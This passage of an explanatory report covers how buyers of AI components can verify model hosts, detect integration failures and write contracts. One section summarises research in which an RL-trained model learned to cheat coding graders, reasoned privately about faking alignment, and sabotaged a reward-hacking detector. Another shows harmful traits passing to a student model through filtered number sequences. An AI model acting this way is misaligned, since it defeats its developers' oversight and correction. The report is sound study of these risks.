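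*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random. They favor certain answers, which differ from model to model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models available through the reseller OpenRouter. The experiment cost about $34.

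A buyer can check a host by comparing the host's answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. The host fails if the two sets differ by more than a chosen threshold. With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of correct models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of incorrect ones. With 16 combinations, or about 240 one-word answers, both error rates were 9.5%, and a check cost at most a few cents, which is cheap enough to repeat every day. As with backdoor scanners, though, an alarm needs a second check, because if one host in ten served the wrong model, about 41% of alarms would be false even at the 7.3% error rate.

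Those trials compared different models, so they don't show how reliably the method would catch a quantised copy of the right one. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model. Ten of these host pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. The cause could be innocent, such as an update that only one host had installed. The method also doesn't cover models that must reason before answering, including some a buyer might want to check.

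### Replaying the host's random choices

*Token-DiFR*, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, is far more precise but needs more access. The buyer must have the weights and know the *seed*, a number that determines every random choice the software makes.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Common serving software then adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A *temperature* setting multiplies the noise, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. With the same seed, the buyer can generate exactly the same noise. It runs the host's whole answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token should have won at each position. The score for one token is

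*(logit + T × noise, for the token that should have won) − (logit + T × noise, for the token the host sent)*,

where *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

Suppose the temperature is 1, and the buyer's copy gives these numbers for three possible next words:

| Word | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| nurse | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
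| clinic | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The host should have sent "nurse". But suppose it runs a 4-bit copy of the model, which gives "doctor" a logit of 5.3 and "nurse" a logit of 4.4. With the same noise, the totals are 5.5 for "doctor" and 5.3 for "nurse", so the host sends "doctor". The buyer's score for that token is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. Rounding differences between chips can also give an honest host a small score when two totals are almost equal. The buyer therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from setups it knows to be honest.

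Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They report that over 98% of tokens matched between an honest host and the buyer's copy. That figure seems to describe the typical case, because for the largest model, 97% matched on one honest setup with a different chip and 95% on one with different software. When the host used 4-bit weights, 92–93% matched.

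On the largest model, a 4-bit host's average score over 300 tokens was higher than an honest host's more than 99.9% of the time. A buyer that wants very few false alarms should use about 1,000 tokens. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Quantising only the stored data about the conversation to 8 bits took up to 10,000 tokens to detect reliably. The standard score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest setups included different chips, but matching the host's hardware and software made this change detectable.

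Replaying an answer can also be three to five times as fast as generating it, because the model reads the finished text instead of writing it. The host does no extra work, but it has to let the customer set the seed and has to disclose how its software uses that seed. If the host refuses, the customer can measure how likely its own copy of the model was to produce the host's tokens. This check can take 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and a dishonest host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

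At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so the check doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to check five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two hosts' results were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A contract that specified the template would have settled whether using the older one was a fault. Checking at a temperature of zero works for finding mistakes, but a dishonest host could run the correct model only for requests with that setting.

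If a host uses a 4-bit model for one request in ten, the buyer can detect it more easily by scoring long answers one at a time than by averaging over all of them. Averaging makes the difference ten times smaller, so the buyer needs roughly a hundred times as many tokens to see it. With separate scoring, the buyer needs only 29 random answers for a 95% chance of including one from the 4-bit model. The team did not test the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up hosting in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

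### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The host can also send a small summary of its *activations*, the numbers that the network calculates to produce each token. The buyer runs the same text through its own copy and compares the results. The team's version, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and doesn't need the seed. It usually adds less than one byte per token, but up to 30 in the hardest case.

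But these fingerprints only show that the ordered model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A host could write the answer any way it liked, even adding an advertisement, then run the text through the correct model and send perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves a cheating host nothing, because it still has to run the correct model. That seems too optimistic. Models read text much faster than they write it, so a host could save money by generating the answer with a smaller model and using the ordered model only to read it. Token-DiFR would catch this, because most of the smaller model's choices would not fit the seed.

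### Why customers of closed models can't replay answers

If the weights are closed, the customer has no copy to run. Song adds that the customer lacks the seed and the hidden parts of the conversation, such as the developer's instructions and the model's private reasoning. If the customer buys through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. If the developer is also the host, the customer can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the original model was the one ordered. An auditor who already has access to the weights, such as an embedded evaluator, could also replay some of the customer's requests.

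Secure hardware offers more direct evidence. Some newer GPUs can act as an enclave for a whole model and sign a statement of which weights and software they loaded. According to Song, earlier tests on NVIDIA's H100 chip found that this reduced output by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one at a time. This takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, but the customer has to trust the chip maker. Song also says that the approach doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs. Nor does a signed statement show that the software works properly, so one from a server with Anthropic's token-dropping bug would still have been valid.

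### What proofs of inference cost

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a host ran the promised model without revealing the weights, but until recently this was far too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one calculation with a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The paper's own method prepares its evidence in milliseconds, but it must reveal some of the weights and assumes that different models' activations are easy to tell apart.

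FlashProve, released in 2026, is much faster than zkLLM. Song reports that its proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. *Sable* (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses. At that speed, proving 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 20 billion weights per token would take about 11 seconds. FlashProve achieved this speed with 1,024 tokens of text, and longer texts take more time per token. *Sable*'s own system has similar speeds on some models but does not yet keep the weights secret, so it wouldn't suit a closed model.

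These proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real servers use rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and then an honest host can't prove the answer it gave. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random part of the calculation. It reports a single run on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Song says that proving 5 of 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds, and that the whole-number version chose the same token as the ordinary one only about 85% of the time.

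Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the calculation the server actually performed, and is designed to keep the weights and hidden instructions secret. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author. With the default settings, a host could skip almost half the calculation, or replace almost half the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose these tolerances because common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly the whole answer. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

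FlashProve-Next took about 570 seconds to prove an answer that a model with only 0.6 billion weights had generated in 5.5 seconds, or roughly 103 times as long. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would still about double the host's total computing. As with a training run, the host must commit to its records before it learns which answers the customer will pick.

Even a perfect proof only shows that the host ran the model it had committed to. The customer still needs evidence that this is the model its evaluator tested, for example a matching hash in the evaluation report.

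### Choosing a check

Replaying answers is the best choice for an open model because it is precise and cheap. For a closed model, a careful buyer can look for mistakes fairly cheaply but has to rely on someone else to rule out deliberate cheating. A one-off check is also weak evidence that a host is honest, because a dishonest host can behave well until the check is over.

| Weights | Main worry | One-off check before accepting | Continuous check |
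|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A careless host | The developer's test suite, then Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Token-DiFR on a few thousand tokens a day; the test suite after each update |
| Open | A dishonest host | Token-DiFR with seeds the buyer chooses, on requests that look ordinary | Token-DiFR on random real requests, scoring long answers one at a time |
| Closed | A careless host | Private test questions; one-word answers compared with the developer's own service, if buying through a reseller | The same tests every day, from several accounts, compared with earlier results |
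| Closed | A dishonest host | A signed statement from secure hardware, or a replay by an auditor with the weights | Signed statements throughout the contract and random replays by the auditor; proofs of random answers once they are cheap and well tested |

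## When every part passes and the whole fails

A host can run exactly the model a customer ordered, and the result can still be useless, because the model has to work with software, data and further training from other firms. The interaction contrast described earlier measures this kind of loss, but it requires testing the components together, which no single supplier can do alone. Researchers have measured such losses at several points between pre-training and hosting.

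### A correct model on working software

Kimi K2 is an open model from Moonshot AI, and vLLM is an open-source program for running models on servers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and gave it Moonshot AI's test of tool calls, which are requests to use tools and must follow a fixed format. In 4,000 test requests, Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot AI's own service and 1,301 on a faster version of that service, all of them valid. On vLLM, it made 248 tool calls, of which 218 were valid.

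The engineer found the main cause by assembling the model's input by hand. Kimi K2's input has to end with a marker that opens the model's turn, and its prompt template code adds the marker only when an option is switched on. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that the template code declares by name. Kimi's code accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it and reported no error. The model then received input that ended after the user's message, and it continued that text instead of replying.

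Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call with no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty entry. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it pasted the code for the list into the conversation.

The last fault involved the label on each tool call. Kimi K2 is designed to use labels like "functions.search:2", but a conversation that began on another system may contain "search:2", and the model sometimes copied that style. vLLM's software then discarded the otherwise valid call because its label had no full stop. Users of Moonshot AI's service didn't have this problem because the service renames old labels before passing them to the model.

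Moonshot AI's Kimi team corrected the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. In the next test, 318 of the model's 1,325 calls were invalid. Some were calls to tools that weren't available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. At the time, vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, a component that Moonshot AI's service uses to block any token that would call an unavailable tool.

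Tests of the separate parts would have missed all of this. The weights were the right ones, so their hash would have matched. vLLM's strictness about options was deliberate. Replaying the host's answers on the buyer's own copy of the model would probably have shown no fault if the buyer also used vLLM, because both copies would have received the same broken text. Testing Moonshot AI's service would have misled a buyer who downloads the weights, because the service includes the renaming and the Enforcer and the download does not. Only a test of the model on the software that would run it could reveal the problem, and Moonshot AI had published such a test.

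### Two programs that disagree about the same weights

Reinforcement learning on language models usually involves two programs. The *inference engine* runs the model to produce attempts at tasks, and the *training engine* calculates how to change the weights. Both load the same weights but round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the inference engine began an answer with "The problem states that". After "states", the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line than to "that".

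The usual correction relies on the *importance ratio*,

*k = p / q*,

where *p* is the probability that the training engine gives to a token and *q* is the probability that the inference engine gave it when writing the attempt. Suppose *q* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.30. In 1,000 attempts, the token will appear about 200 times, although by the training engine's probabilities it should appear 300 times. Giving each appearance a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 makes up the difference.

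To find out whether the mismatch alone does harm, the team built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine's probabilities exactly by using the same model code and fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 30 billion weights twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, using a simple form of RL without the usual safeguards. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. The inference engine was the only difference between the runs, so the mismatch alone caused the collapse.

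Common RL methods are more complicated. They use each batch of attempts for several updates and compare each token's new probability with its old one, so they need a record of the old probabilities. With a model of 1.7 billion weights, the team tried both usual sources for this record, and both failed:

- **The training engine recalculates the old probabilities.** The attempts didn't come from these probabilities, so the updates were biased, especially for attempts that scored below average. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps and eventually to almost zero.
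- **The inference engine reports the probabilities it used.** The updates then improve the model as the training engine calculates it, and some of the improvement doesn't carry over to the inference engine. In a short check early in training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. The reward ended at around 0.4.

With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93. When the training engine recalculated the probabilities, a standard measure of how much the model had changed stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling. A buyer watching that measure would have missed the decline.

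#### Three ways to correct the mismatch

Making the two engines identical removes the problem at its source, but fixing the order of calculations slows them down. A developer can instead adjust the training. The VeXact team found that combining two existing corrections gave results close to those with matching engines. One correction limits the importance ratio of single tokens, and the other discards any attempt with too much accumulated mismatch. Without VeXact for comparison, though, a developer has to guess where to set these limits.

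Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts, and their probabilities can then differ a lot. Weighting by the exact ratio is correct on average, but a few enormous ratios make the updates very noisy. Yu and colleagues therefore look for the best way to limit the ratio. They show that

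*k = p + (1 − p)d*,

where *d* measures how much the engines disagree about the token's odds. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

Suppose *d* is 3. For an unlikely token with *p* = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. For a likely one with *p* = 0.99, it is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. A fixed limit of 2 would reduce the weight of the unlikely token but not the likely one, although the engines disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues instead limit *d*, to 3.3 in their main experiments, so neither token would exceed the limit.

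On one model, their method raised the average score on five mathematics tests to 34.78, compared with 30.99 without correction and 31.40 with a fixed limit of 2. The best earlier method reached 34.18, so it already provided much of the gain. A badly chosen limit was worse than no correction. With a fixed limit of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as their method, the score fell to 8.88, far below the 28.93 the model had scored before any RL.

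In many large systems, the inference engine also keeps generating attempts with old weights after the training engine has updated its own. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits the mismatch into a part caused by rounding and a part caused by old weights. When the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, the rounding part stayed at roughly 2% per token throughout training, but the part caused by old weights grew about a hundredfold because each biased update moved the training engine further from the weights the inference engine was using.

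The two parts need different corrections. One method, *score centering*, subtracts the change to the weights that would occur only because the two engines' probabilities differ. In runs of 40 steps on number puzzles, a small model trained this way with an 8-bit inference engine reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as with no mismatch. When the mismatch came from old weights instead, it reached only 12.2%, up from 8.2% before training. Combining centering with importance ratios gave 32.0%.

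Li and colleagues propose correcting the two parts separately and updating the inference engine's weights when the ratios become too uneven. They measure unevenness by the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the average squared ratio. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0 and the other half a ratio of 2, the average squared ratio is 2 and the effective sample size is one half, since only half the tokens contribute. They update the weights when it falls below one half. On the smaller of two models, the new method was no more accurate than the combination above, at 31.7%. On the larger one, updating the weights prevented collapses that the rest of the method didn't prevent.

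| Remedy | What has to change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calculations in both engines (VeXact) | The inference and training engines | Stable training on models with 1.7 and 30 billion weights |
| Limit single ratios and discard badly mismatched attempts | The training engine | Close to VeXact at 1.7 billion weights |
| Limit the disagreement about odds (Yu and colleagues) | The training engine | Average score of 34.78, against 30.99 without correction |
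| Correct rounding and old weights separately (Li and colleagues) | The training engine, and when the inference engine gets new weights | Stayed close to training without mismatch for 40 steps |

These experiments covered only mathematics and number puzzles, on models much smaller than frontier models, but they cast doubt on a natural way to divide the work, in which one firm generates the attempts and another does the training. The small differences that a hosting check allows in an honest host's outputs may be too large for RL. Replaying the training steps wouldn't reveal the problem either, for the same reason it can't reveal a faulty grader.

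### Longer pre-training can make a worse assistant

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a buyer of a pre-trained model takes the natural approach of testing it on delivery and picking the checkpoint with the best score. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each one.

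Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it was trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as good as one trained on 1.5 trillion. A supplier paid by the token would have charged 30% more for the 3-trillion-token version than for the better one, and the buyer's test on delivery would have seemed to justify the price.

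This seems to happen because longer pre-training makes a model more fragile. When the team added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but the model may then learn less from the fine-tuning data.

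Springer and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified model that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose a pattern has strength *σ*, the model works with *d* numbers at a time, and the noise has size *γ*. Learning that pattern then changes the error of the noisy model by at least

*σ(2dγ² − σ)*.

When *σ* is below *2dγ²*, this is positive, so the noisy model gets worse. Later patterns are weaker, so beyond some point all further training makes the noisy model worse. More noise makes that point come earlier, which suggests the best length of pre-training depends on how much the next supplier will change the weights.

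The evidence for large models is weak. The team did not find the effect in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The public OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from points in training with different learning rates, which may account for part of the result. Experiments without this problem used models with at most 90 million weights. A buyer of a frontier model shouldn't assume that less pre-training is better, but has good reason to fine-tune a few checkpoints before choosing one.

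### The same tasks can be worth a lot or nothing

The value of RL tasks also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems so that they could control every stage. They pre-trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 steps, then applied RL with problems of various lengths and checked whether the model could solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts.

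RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the model already knew, improved this measure by as much as 42%. On problems that pre-training had already covered, RL made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it still solved no new ones within 128 attempts. A set of 12-step problems would therefore be valuable for this model but nearly worthless for one that had already mastered 20 steps.

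The same study also tested whether RL could carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. This failed when at most 0.1% of the pre-training data came from the new setting, but it worked with 1%, even though those examples were all very simple. The results of a firm that sells tasks about schools may therefore depend on a small fraction of someone else's dataset. With the same total computing, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone.

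If a buyer could predict these results from the base model, it would know which tasks to order. Qu (2026) tried this in *Primitives and Paths* with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Qu taught three small models both operations separately, and they then performed each one almost perfectly. But none solved any of 150 problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

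The models were equivalent by these measurements, but the same RL procedure raised one model's success rate from zero to 47.6%, while the other two learned nothing. Qu later found that the successful model had solved six of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once before RL began, which gave the training something to reward. If it solved each of those only once, it succeeded in about one attempt in 21,000. At that rate, a test with 9,600 attempts, like Qu's, would record no successes more often than not.

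After just 100 examples of combined operations, the two models that had learned nothing succeeded in about 5% and 6% of attempts, and RL then raised those rates to 31% and 45%. Qu concludes that for RL to work, the model must be able to reach some complete solutions, and admits that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to improve predictions. This is a toy task, but the result suggests that a buyer should test a base model on the actual RL tasks, which may come from a supplier the buyer hasn't chosen yet.

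### Clean data that carries a trait

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained an ordinary copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

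Harmful traits can spread in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher model had learned to give malicious answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but the student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time.

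The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the starting weights differ, imitating the same text can require quite different changes.

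A buyer's tests of the dataset would therefore find nothing wrong. The numbers contain no message that a reader could recognise, and the base model is fine before training. A small training trial is otherwise the best test of a dataset, but here it could miss the problem because the small model would usually have different starting weights. For the same reason, the dataset can harm one customer's model without harming another's.

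*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier defences require knowing which trait to look for. Its own method for detecting the effect, STIFLE, looks for a change that appears consistently across tasks. The buyer gets several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. The teacher's trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task.

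Suppose three fine-tuning runs move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in a direction associated with a trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in a direction associated with programming skill. The average change is larger for programming (5 compared with 1), but so is the variance (10.7 compared with 0.0067). Dividing the average by the variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for programming, so the trait stands out. STIFLE does the equivalent calculation for all directions at once.

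The buyer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see how the model behaves. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the exaggerated model started mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

Egan and colleagues warn that STIFLE always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, so someone has to interpret the result. It can also fail if the trait helps with the tasks or appears in only some of the datasets. They tested it on preferences for animals, and nobody yet knows how well it would find a subtle political bias. The method requires several datasets from one teacher, which a buyer of a single dataset won't have.

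Subliminal learning may be less of a threat in practice than the owl experiment suggests. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. However, laboratories commonly train new models on text from their own earlier ones, which is when the teacher and student are most likely to share a base model.

### A bad habit that spreads

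Models can also learn a general lesson from a narrow fault in their training tasks. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. They gave a pre-trained model documents describing several tricks, such as ending a program early in a way that the grader counts as success. They then trained it with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be vulnerable to these tricks.

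The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training with chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it worked more independently. A buyer who tested it only in conversation would have accepted it.

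Preventing the cheating reduced the spread, as did safety training on more varied situations. Surprisingly, so did adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, also works against subliminal learning if the developer knows which trait is being passed on.

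This case fits the pattern less well than the others, because a thorough acceptance test of the environments should find many of the loopholes. But every search misses some, and the number that remain is a poor guide to how much harm they will do. In Anthropic's experiment, one line of instructions changed the harm severalfold while the environments and graders stayed the same. If one firm supplies the environments and another writes the instructions and does the safety training, nobody can predict the model's character from an audit of the environments. The researchers taught the model the tricks beforehand, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with a model that had to discover them.

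### Which failures a better specification can repair

Some of these failures happened because nobody wrote down a requirement that would have been easy to state. Others would remain even if every firm wrote a perfect contract for its own part, because the right requirement depends on what another firm does. To tell the two kinds apart, a buyer can ask whether it could write the missing requirement before the other suppliers make their choices, and whether that requirement would still be right afterwards.

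| Failure | What a better specification can fix | What still depends on another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 on vLLM | The template, the labels and the blocking of unavailable tools | Almost nothing |
| Mismatch between engines | Identical calculations in both engines | If that is too slow, the right correction depends on the inference engine's precision and how often it gets new weights |
| Length of pre-training | The number of tokens, but not which number is best | How much later training changes the weights |
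| Choice of RL tasks | The tasks' format and number of steps | Whether those tasks suit the base model |
| Subliminal learning | Disclosure of the model that wrote the data | Whether the buyer's model shares its base |
| Spread of reward hacking | Removal of known loopholes | The training instructions and later safety training |

The Kimi case can be fixed. Once the engineer had found the faults, anyone could write down requirements that would apply to any host. The mismatch between engines can also be fixed if the buyer accepts slower calculations.

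Pre-training length is different, because the best length depends on how the model will be fine-tuned. A contract can require 2.3 trillion tokens, and the buyer can check that the supplier used them. But 2.3 trillion was better than 3 trillion only for a particular kind of fine-tuning, and 3 trillion may be better if the next supplier changes the weights less. A more detailed pre-training contract wouldn't help. RL tasks have the same problem, because the right difficulty changes with every new base model.

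Subliminal learning and the spread of reward hacking fall in between. Requiring a supplier to disclose which model wrote a dataset is useful and easy. But a ban on teacher models that share the buyer's base model would also exclude text from the buyer's own earlier models, and the list of banned teachers would change whenever the buyer switched base models.

### Are these teething troubles?

A supporter of specialised suppliers could reply that every young industry has parts that don't fit. The Kimi and vLLM teams found their faults and repaired most of them. VeXact shows that engineers can remove the mismatch between engines, and faster versions of its methods are on the way. Most of the more worrying results come from small models, and the overtraining effect did not appear at 7 billion weights. On this view, AI developers will agree on standards, and the failures will become rare.

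This is a good argument about unwritten interfaces. Standard templates and calculations would prevent the Kimi faults and reduce the mismatch, but new techniques keep creating new interfaces. For example, low-precision inference and mixture-of-experts models reduce computation but make the mismatch worse. None of these studies tracked failure rates over time, so they can't show whether the problems are becoming rarer.

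The argument is much weaker for the stages of training, because each stage changes the weights that the next one starts from. A standard can fix the format of a checkpoint, but the best length of pre-training would still depend on the fine-tuning that follows. A reliable way to predict the effect of one stage from measurements of the previous one would help, because a buyer could then measure the base model and calculate which tasks to order. Qu's three models show how far off this is, since they looked the same in every test but only one of them learned anything.

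## Contracting for parts that cannot be checked alone

A buyer can accept a base model, a set of tasks and a fine-tuning run that all pass their own tests, and still end up with a bad model, as happened in several of the experiments above. The buyer can guard against this by testing the parts together, holding back some of the payment until the finished model works, making one firm responsible for the result, choosing a kind of model whose parts are easier to separate, or combining these options.

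### Testing the parts together

In a combined trial, the buyer runs every stage at small scale with the new part in place. When new RL tasks arrive, for instance, the buyer pre-trains a small model on its usual data, fine-tunes it, applies RL with the new tasks, and compares the result with a trial that used the old tasks. The buyer should run the first trial before accepting the part.

The buyer should repeat the trial whenever another part changes. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update to one firm's model can break products built on it, and that firms further down the chain sometimes can't undo the damage. Each contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available until the buyer has tested the new one. The buyer also needs each supplier's permission to test that supplier's part alongside other firms' work.

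Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, provide some evidence that testing parts separately is a poor substitute for testing them together. They collected 61 language models from academic researchers and tried 14 ways of combining up to 32 of them. For 16 of the strongest, they compared each model's score on its own with the change in the group's score when they added it. The correlation was below 0.18 in every setting, so a model's own score was a poor guide to its value to the group. The correlation may have been lower because all 16 models were good, and the study tested finished models rather than stages of training. Still, a buyer who chose models by their individual scores could easily have missed the ones that helped the group most.

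Combined trials use a lot of compute when parts change often. If every change needs a trial, eight parts that each change four times a year require 32 trials a year. If each trial uses 2% of the compute of a full training run, the year's trials use 64% of a full run's compute, or 192% if each trial is run three times to reduce noise.

It is cheaper to have all the suppliers deliver on the same date and test all eight changes at once. If the model gets worse, the buyer restores the old versions of four parts and tests again, then keeps halving the set of parts that could be at fault. Three further trials are enough to find a single faulty part. But if each half of the changes works without the other and the two fail together, two or more of the changes conflict, and the search takes longer.

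Results from small trials may also not hold at full size. The harm from overlong pre-training appeared in a model with 1 billion weights but not in models with 7 billion, so a small trial could reject a part that would work well at full size. Other faults may appear only at full size, and no affordable trial will find those.

### Withholding part of the payment

If a fault may take months to appear, the buyer can keep back part of the fee until then. The sum has to be large enough to make careful work worthwhile for the supplier. Let *S* be what the supplier saves by working carelessly, *H* the sum withheld, and *d* the chance that the buyer detects careless work and keeps the money. A careless supplier gains *S* and loses *dH* on average, so careful work pays only if

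*dH > S*, or *H > S / d*.

The data firm in the earlier example could save $60,000 by skipping its checks. If the buyer has a 40% chance of detecting this, it must withhold at least $60,000 / 0.4 = $150,000. With a 10% chance, it must withhold $600,000. If that is more than the whole fee, the supplier would have to post a bond or the buyer would have to find a better test.

Suppliers will charge more if they have to wait for payment. If a firm borrows at 10% a year, waiting a year for $150,000 costs it $15,000. A start-up with one or two customers might not be able to wait. The buyer keeps the money if it finds a fault, so a neutral party should hold the sum and settle disputes.

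The rule assumes that a careful supplier always gets paid eventually. That assumption fails when the buyer can see that the model is bad but can't tell who caused it. Hopkins and colleagues describe formally how different combinations of upstream choices can produce a model that behaves the same way, so nobody can work backwards from its behaviour to the choice at fault.

A buyer in this position might release the money only if the finished model reaches a target. Let *f* be the chance that a supplier loses the money despite careful work. Carelessness now raises its chance of losing the money only from *f* to *d*, so the rule becomes

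*(d − f)H > S*.

Suppose the model misses its target 50% of the time if the data firm is careless, and 30% of the time even if it is careful, because other suppliers also make mistakes. The buyer must then withhold at least $60,000 / 0.2 = $300,000. A careful data firm would still lose $90,000 of this on average, and would add at least that much to its price. If carelessness raised the chance of failure only from 30% to 32%, the buyer would have to withhold at least $3 million, which is the problem of joint output described earlier.

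A combined trial can show which part caused a failure, which raises *d* and lowers *f*. But sometimes the parts don't work together even though every supplier did careful work. Withholding money can't prevent such failures, so the contract should specify who bears the loss. Withholding money also won't deter a supplier that plants a backdoor for an outside payment much larger than the sum withheld.

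### Making one firm responsible

The buyer can instead pay another firm to be the integrator and choose the suppliers. The buyer then needs only one main acceptance test and has one firm to hold to account. The integrator is also better able to prevent failures, because it can run combined trials and change one part to suit another.

The integrator will charge for taking the risk. If there is a 15% chance of a failure that costs $2 million, it needs at least $300,000 on top of the cost of its work. It must also be able to pay if the failure happens, since a small firm that goes bankrupt leaves the buyer with the loss. The integrator still has to work out which supplier was at fault to recover its money. It may do much of the work itself to avoid having to do this, and then the buyer has in effect hired a single developer.

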